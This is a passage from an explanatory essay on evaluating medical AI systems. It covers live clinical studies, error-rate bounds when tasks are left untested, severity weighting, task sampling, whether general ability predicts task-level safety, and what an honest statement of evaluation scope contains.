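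Clinicians at Penda rated 31% of the first version's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The safety review found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the detailed responses. If both rates applied to the same responses, clinicians would have approved more than nine in ten of the potentially harmful ones. The two studies covered different mixes of requests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to treat a positive rating as evidence of safety.

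### How natural the mix of tasks is

The main argument for live studies is that they include tasks in their natural mix and reveal problems that test designers would not expect. In Kenya, live use exposed three problems that a benchmark of tidy vignettes would probably have missed. The model read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower levels are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Some clinicians finished their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even correct advice came too late.

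But the mix of tasks reflects normal use of only one product in one place. When Penda replaced the button with automatic checks, the tasks changed even though the patients and the model were much the same. Only 14 of the 1,469 patients in the safety review were 60 or older, and 39 had heart or circulation problems. The review is therefore weak evidence about a 62-year-old with chest pain and failing kidneys, and a clinic in a richer country with older patients would need its own study.

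A natural mix of cases also contains few where an error is most dangerous, and researchers often exclude those for good reasons. Patients in the Boston study had to have a single complaint, speak English and own a computer. The Kenyan trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a telemedicine study in which an AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 visits that passed a filter based on the system's confidence. In the visits the filter removed, the match was 87.0%.

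Supervision makes these studies ethical, but it hides what the system would do alone. Once a physician has explained when to go to hospital, researchers can't tell what the patient would have done otherwise. Patients in Boston also knew someone was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE or try to mislead it. In Kenya, clinicians often ignored the tool, which prevented some harm and some benefit. The patient outcomes therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and the clinician. That is the right measure for a hospital that will keep a clinician in charge, but it can't justify letting the tool act alone.

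Penda's silent mode, in which AI Consult ran without showing its alerts, is a partial solution. A hospital could run a system this way for all its patients, including emergencies, and have specialists review the advice it would have given, sampling more of the rare and dangerous cases. This would work better for AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes, than for AMIE, which has to question patients itself. The hospital would also have to decide in advance who sees a silent alert, since the young adult with chest pain died after the tool had flagged the danger.

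## What untested tasks do to an overall safety claim

A hospital that wants to know how often a system makes severe errors needs one rate for everything its staff ask. That rate is an average over tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up:

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here wᵢ is the use share of task i, with all shares adding up to 1, and hᵢ is the fraction of answers on that task that contain a severe error. If nobody has tested a task, its hᵢ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the evidence gives a range for H instead of a single figure.

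Of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence, 13.9% concern diagnosis and 33.1% concern treatment. This example uses those shares with invented error rates. Suppose an evaluation covers only diagnosis and finds severe errors in 2% of answers. Diagnosis then adds 0.139 × 0.02, or about 0.003, to H, the severe error rate across all questions. The untested 86.1% of questions could add anywhere from 0 to 0.861, so H lies between 0.3% and 86.4%. If a second evaluation finds severe errors in 8% of treatment answers, the range narrows to between 2.9% and 55.9%.

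The width of the range always equals the untested tasks' share of use. Testing another 10,000 diagnostic cases would make the 2% estimate more precise but barely narrow the range.

Nobody expects untested tasks to fail every time, so an evaluator might assume that they go wrong in at most 10% of answers.

| Tasks tested | Untested share of requests | H with no assumption | H if untested tasks err at most 10% of the time |
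|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 86.1% | 0.3% to 86.4% | 0.3% to 8.9% |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 53.0% | 2.9% to 55.9% | 2.9% to 8.2% |

Most of each upper limit in the last column comes from the assumption about untested tasks, so the column is less useful than it looks. With only diagnosis tested, the assumption accounts for 8.6 of the 8.9 percentage points. Testing treatment as well, which makes up a third of all requests, lowers the limit by only 0.7 points. Changing the assumption has a much larger effect. In the first version of NOHARM, the worst of 31 models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases. If that were the limit for untested tasks, H could reach 14.7% even with both tasks tested.

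A company that advertises the 2% as the error rate of its whole product is also assuming that untested tasks go wrong exactly as often as diagnosis does. Once treatment is tested too, the same reasoning gives 6.2%, the average over the tested requests, so the advertised rate would triple even though the product had not changed.

A tested task can also include kinds of requests that were not tested. Xiao and colleagues point out that most medical datasets combine tidy facts with multiple-choice questions, unlike most clinical work. If only a fifth of real treatment questions resembled the test cases, the treatment evaluation would cover 6.6% of all requests instead of 33.1%, and the upper end of the range would rise from 55.9% to 80.3%.

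### What a result of zero errors rules out

If a system's true rate of severe error is p, the chance of seeing no severe errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the limit of about 3% for the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot, and a limit of about 0.3% for 1,000 cases.

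If an evaluator draws 100 questions at random from OpenEvidence's log, about 14 will concern diagnosis and about 33 will concern treatment. If specialists find no severe error in any answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the severe error rate of 21% for diagnosis and about 9% for treatment. The rule is only approximate for as few as 14 cases, and the exact limit for diagnosis is 19%.

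These limits are compatible with the 3% limit for the whole sample. If diagnosis went wrong 19% of the time and every other task were perfect, H would be 0.139 × 0.19, or 2.6%. A random sample of real questions can set an upper limit on H without any list of tasks, because each task appears roughly as often as people use it. But a clinic that used the system only for diagnosis could not rely on the 3% limit. A task that makes up one request in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample.

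The calculation also requires independent cases. A model may get all 16 versions of one vignette right or all of them wrong, so they give much less information about its error rate than 16 different patients would.

### Weighting errors by severity

H counts an error that costs a patient a night in hospital the same as one that kills. To distinguish them, an evaluator can multiply each task's error rate by sᵢ, the average severity of its severe errors:

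S = Σ wᵢhᵢsᵢ

The next example adds triage, a rare task with a use share of 0.1%. An avoidable night in hospital has a severity of 1 and a death 50. The use share for triage, the error rates and the severities are invented.

| Task | Use share | Severe-error rate | Average severity | Share of all severe errors | Share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 33.1% | 8% | 2 | 89.9% | 68.9% |
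| Diagnosis | 13.9% | 2% | 5 | 9.4% | 18.1% |
| Triage | 0.1% | 20% | 50 | 0.7% | 13.0% |

Triage accounts for fewer than one in 100 severe errors but about an eighth of the expected harm. If nobody had tested triage, its error rate could be as high as 100%, which would add 0.001 × 1 × 50 = 0.05 to S. Treatment adds 0.053, with more than 300 times as many requests. The share of requests that involve untested tasks can therefore be a very poor guide to how much harm remains unexamined.

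The result depends on the severity scale, and no calculation can show how many nights in hospital are equivalent to a death. If the worst error had a severity of 24 instead of 50, triage's share of S would fall to 6.7%. An evaluator would therefore do better to publish the error rates separately from the severities, so that a hospital can substitute its own severities.

### Choosing which tasks to test

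Testing the most common tasks first is the quickest way to narrow the range for H. On OpenEvidence, good evaluations of treatment, drug information and diagnosis would leave only 38.9% of physicians' questions untested. But this order would leave a rare task such as triage until near the end, however dangerous its errors were.

A taxonomy such as MedHELM's can include tasks that are rare or that nobody has brought to the system yet, so it is useful before a product has any users. It doesn't show how often each task comes up in use, so its results cannot be combined into H without a log. Its coverage also depends on whose work its makers had in mind, as MedHELM's lack of a dosing task suggests. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that Deborah Raji and colleagues raise a similar objection to exam-based tests, which they say draw on physicians'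 knowledge and don't properly represent information from nurses and other staff.

Other evaluators choose tasks by risk. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB). A committee of clinicians and technical experts agreed on its 30 criteria and weighted each from 1 to 5 for clinical risk. Seventeen criteria concern safety, including wrong doses, fatal drug interactions and missed allergies, and the other 13 concern effectiveness, such as diagnosing common conditions and planning follow-up. Specialists developed and reviewed 2,069 open-ended questions covering 26 hospital departments.

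Six models from the first half of 2025 averaged 57.2% overall, but scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions (those weighted 4 or 5) than on the rest. An evaluator who had tested only the lower-risk questions would have overestimated how well the models did on the high-risk ones. The gap between some pairs of tasks was much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.55 on diagnosing common conditions and 0.25 on avoiding fatal drug interactions.

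Several features of the study suggest that the 13.3% drop is a rough figure. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.10 on common diagnoses and 0.01 on fatal interactions, so low that a technical fault seems more likely than a lack of knowledge. Thirteen of the 30 criteria allow no partial credit, and if these were more common among the high-risk questions, the scoring would explain part of the drop. Nine of the researchers work for Medlinker, whose model came first by a wide margin, though this casts more doubt on the ranking than on the drop.

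CSEDB's total score is a weighted average, like H, but it weights criteria by risk instead of use. A criterion's influence on the total also depends on how many questions the specialists wrote for it. The total is therefore not an estimate of how much harm a system would do in practice. A hospital could combine CSEDB's results for separate criteria with its own use shares, provided the questions resembled those its staff ask.

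Of these methods, only sampling from logs measures H directly. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive cases, which include the unclear presentations that people tend to leave out when they choose cases by hand. The main drawbacks are that logs exist only once the system is in use, and that a plain random sample contains few dangerous cases.

An evaluator can fix the second problem by sampling each task separately and then weighting the results by use share. Statisticians have a formula for dividing a fixed number of cases among tasks. To estimate S as precisely as possible, the number of cases for each task should be proportional to

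wᵢ × sᵢ × √(hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))

With the invented figures above, the formula would assign about 605 of 1,000 cases to treatment, 328 to diagnosis and 67 to triage. A sample in proportion to use would include only two triage cases. The formula needs a guess at each error rate before testing begins, so a small pilot has to come first. It also can't allocate cases to a task that nobody has identified, but a taxonomy can help find such tasks.

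### The argument from general ability

Testing each task separately may be unnecessary if ability carries over from one task to another. A language model uses the same network to diagnose an illness, choose a drug and check a dose, and a model that is better at one of these is usually better at the others. New models also appear every few months, so results for every task may be out of date before anyone can use them. On this view, evaluators should measure general ability well, check a few dangerous tasks and spend the rest of the money elsewhere. Medical licensing exams similarly do not test doctors on every task the licence permits.

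Scores on general benchmarks support this view. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation between models on many tests could come from a single underlying ability. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

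Models also scored higher in all eight comparisons with physicians listed in the supplement to a 2026 Nature Medicine comment, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The tasks ranged from published diagnostic puzzles to typed consultations with patient actors. In one study of care over several visits, 95% of the model's first-visit management plans were appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians'.

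Any common factor behind models' scores on different tasks may be weaker among current models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The main factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. The high early figures may also be inflated because newer models were better than older ones at everything, which would produce strong correlations even between unrelated skills.

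The medical evidence is mixed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared models' scores across 38 specialties. Scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology, and lung and critical care had correlations above 0.9 with one another, while pathology and radiation oncology were less closely related to the other specialties. However, these correlations are between subjects rather than tasks, so a model could do equally well in cardiology and haematology while being much worse at dose checks in both.

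*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing tasks. It ranks 71 models on exam questions and compares that ranking with those from other medical benchmarks, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Compared with the exam ranking | Models in common | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| MedHELM, all tasks | 6 | 0.73 |
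| Safety and ethics | 14 | 0.55 |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.49 |
| Experts' preferences on medical questions | 21 | 0.48 |
| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.32 |
| Summarising notes | 14 | −0.28 |

A tau of 0.55 means that the two rankings agree on about 78% of pairs of models, so the exam ranking contains information about safety. The last two results could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues interpret the weak link with summarising as a sign that their test measures medical reasoning rather than general language skill. Hospitals therefore have a reason not to rely on exam results to judge how well a model writes summaries, which were the most common patient-care request on the Scout platform.

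*FDARxBench* (2026) may offer a stronger counterexample. It tested models on questions that required combining several passages from drug documents, and their scores had a correlation of −0.41 with their MedQA scores. Models that did better on the exam tended to do worse on the documents, but a correlation of this size can easily arise by chance when few models are tested.

Ability may not carry over even between two tests of the same knowledge. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question with ten real patient notes that involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the exam questions but only 28% of the real cases. When it had answered the exam question correctly, its accuracy on the matching cases was still only 29%. The other six models gained between 3 and 14 points. Across all seven models, accuracy on the exam and on the real cases was almost uncorrelated. The models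 are old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They still weaken the comparison with licensing exams. Alaa and colleagues point out that decades of observing human doctors shaped those exams, and see no compelling reason to assume that they work the same way for language models.

### Better models and acceptable error rates

Even if models' error rates on different tasks were perfectly correlated, the rates on tested tasks would not reveal the rates on untested ones. Suppose three models make severe errors in 1%, 2% and 3% of diagnoses and in 10%, 20% and 30% of dose checks. One common factor explains all the variation between these models, but each makes severe errors ten times as often in dose checks as in diagnoses. Testing only diagnosis would identify the best model but not reveal that it makes severe errors in 10%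 of dose checks.

One of the eight studies in the Nature Medicine supplement shows something similar. In simulated emergency care, the AI system diagnosed 87.8% of patients correctly and requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 78.1% and 38.3% for physicians. No one could have inferred from the system's diagnostic accuracy alone that it would omit nearly half the relevant procedures.

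A factor that explains 75% of the variation in benchmark scores can still leave large errors in predicting individual scores. If every benchmark depends on the factor equally, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.75, so a score on one accounts for 0.75², or 56%, of the variation in the other. The typical error in predicting the second score is still about two-thirds as large as it would be without the first. This is consistent with the NOHARM results, in which general benchmarks helped to identify weak models but did much less to separate the best ones.

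General ability is more persuasive as an argument about relative safety. A hospital may only need to know whether a system makes fewer severe errors than its doctors would without it. If uᵢ is the doctors' error rate on task i, the difference in overall error rates is Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − uᵢ). Suppose the system's error rate is 5 points lower than the doctors' on diagnosis and treatment, which make up 47% of requests. Its error rate on all other requests would have to average about 4.4 points higher than theirs to cancel that advantage. That is possible, but less likely for a system that has had a lower error rate than doctors on every task tested so far.

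The argument can also support a limit like the 10% in the first example. If earlier models have been tested on both diagnosis and dose checks, an evaluator can use their results to estimate a new model's error rate on dose checks from its diagnostic score, with a margin for error. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, but evaluators would still have to test several models on each important task first, and recheck the estimate when a model is built or trained differently.

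### What an honest statement of scope contains

Alaa and colleagues want every benchmark to come with explicit claims that hospitals can check against their own data. Claims about a product should also be explicit and checkable. McKinney and colleagues point to the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist, which emphasises results for each task. They also advise specifying a fixed model version, since an updated model may behave differently. The invented statement below applies these recommendations to the example with both tasks tested.

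| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.1, with web search on; no changes during testing |
| Users | Physicians in US hospitals; not patients, and not other staff |
| Use shares | Diagnosis 13.9%, treatment 33.1%, from the previous six months' log |
| Test cases | 300 real questions for each task, drawn at random; specialists graded the free-text answers |
| Severe errors | Diagnosis 2% (95% interval about 1% to 4%); treatment 8% (about 5% to 12%) |
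| Not tested | Drug information, triage, record summaries and all other requests: 53% of use |
| Overall rate | 2.9% to 55.9%; at most 8.2% if untested tasks err no more than 10% of the time |
| Reason for the 10% | Results of three earlier versions on drug information; no evidence for triage or summaries |
| Valid until | A new version, a new group of users or a marked change in the use shares |

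The 8.2% figure still doesn't account for uncertainty in the test results. Using the upper ends of both intervals raises it to 9.8%. A full statement would also define a severe error. It would list the most dangerous untested tasks separately, because the 53% includes both requests to explain a guideline and questions about whether a patient needs an ambulance.

A hospital could act on such a statement. It might allow the system for diagnosis, require a pharmacist to check treatment advice, and block questions about urgency until someone had tested the system on them. The hospital could also replace the use shares with its own. If half its requests concerned treatment and the other half diagnosis, nothing would be untested and H would be 5%. If most of its staff wanted record summaries, it would learn almost nothing from the evaluation about the errors they were likely to see.
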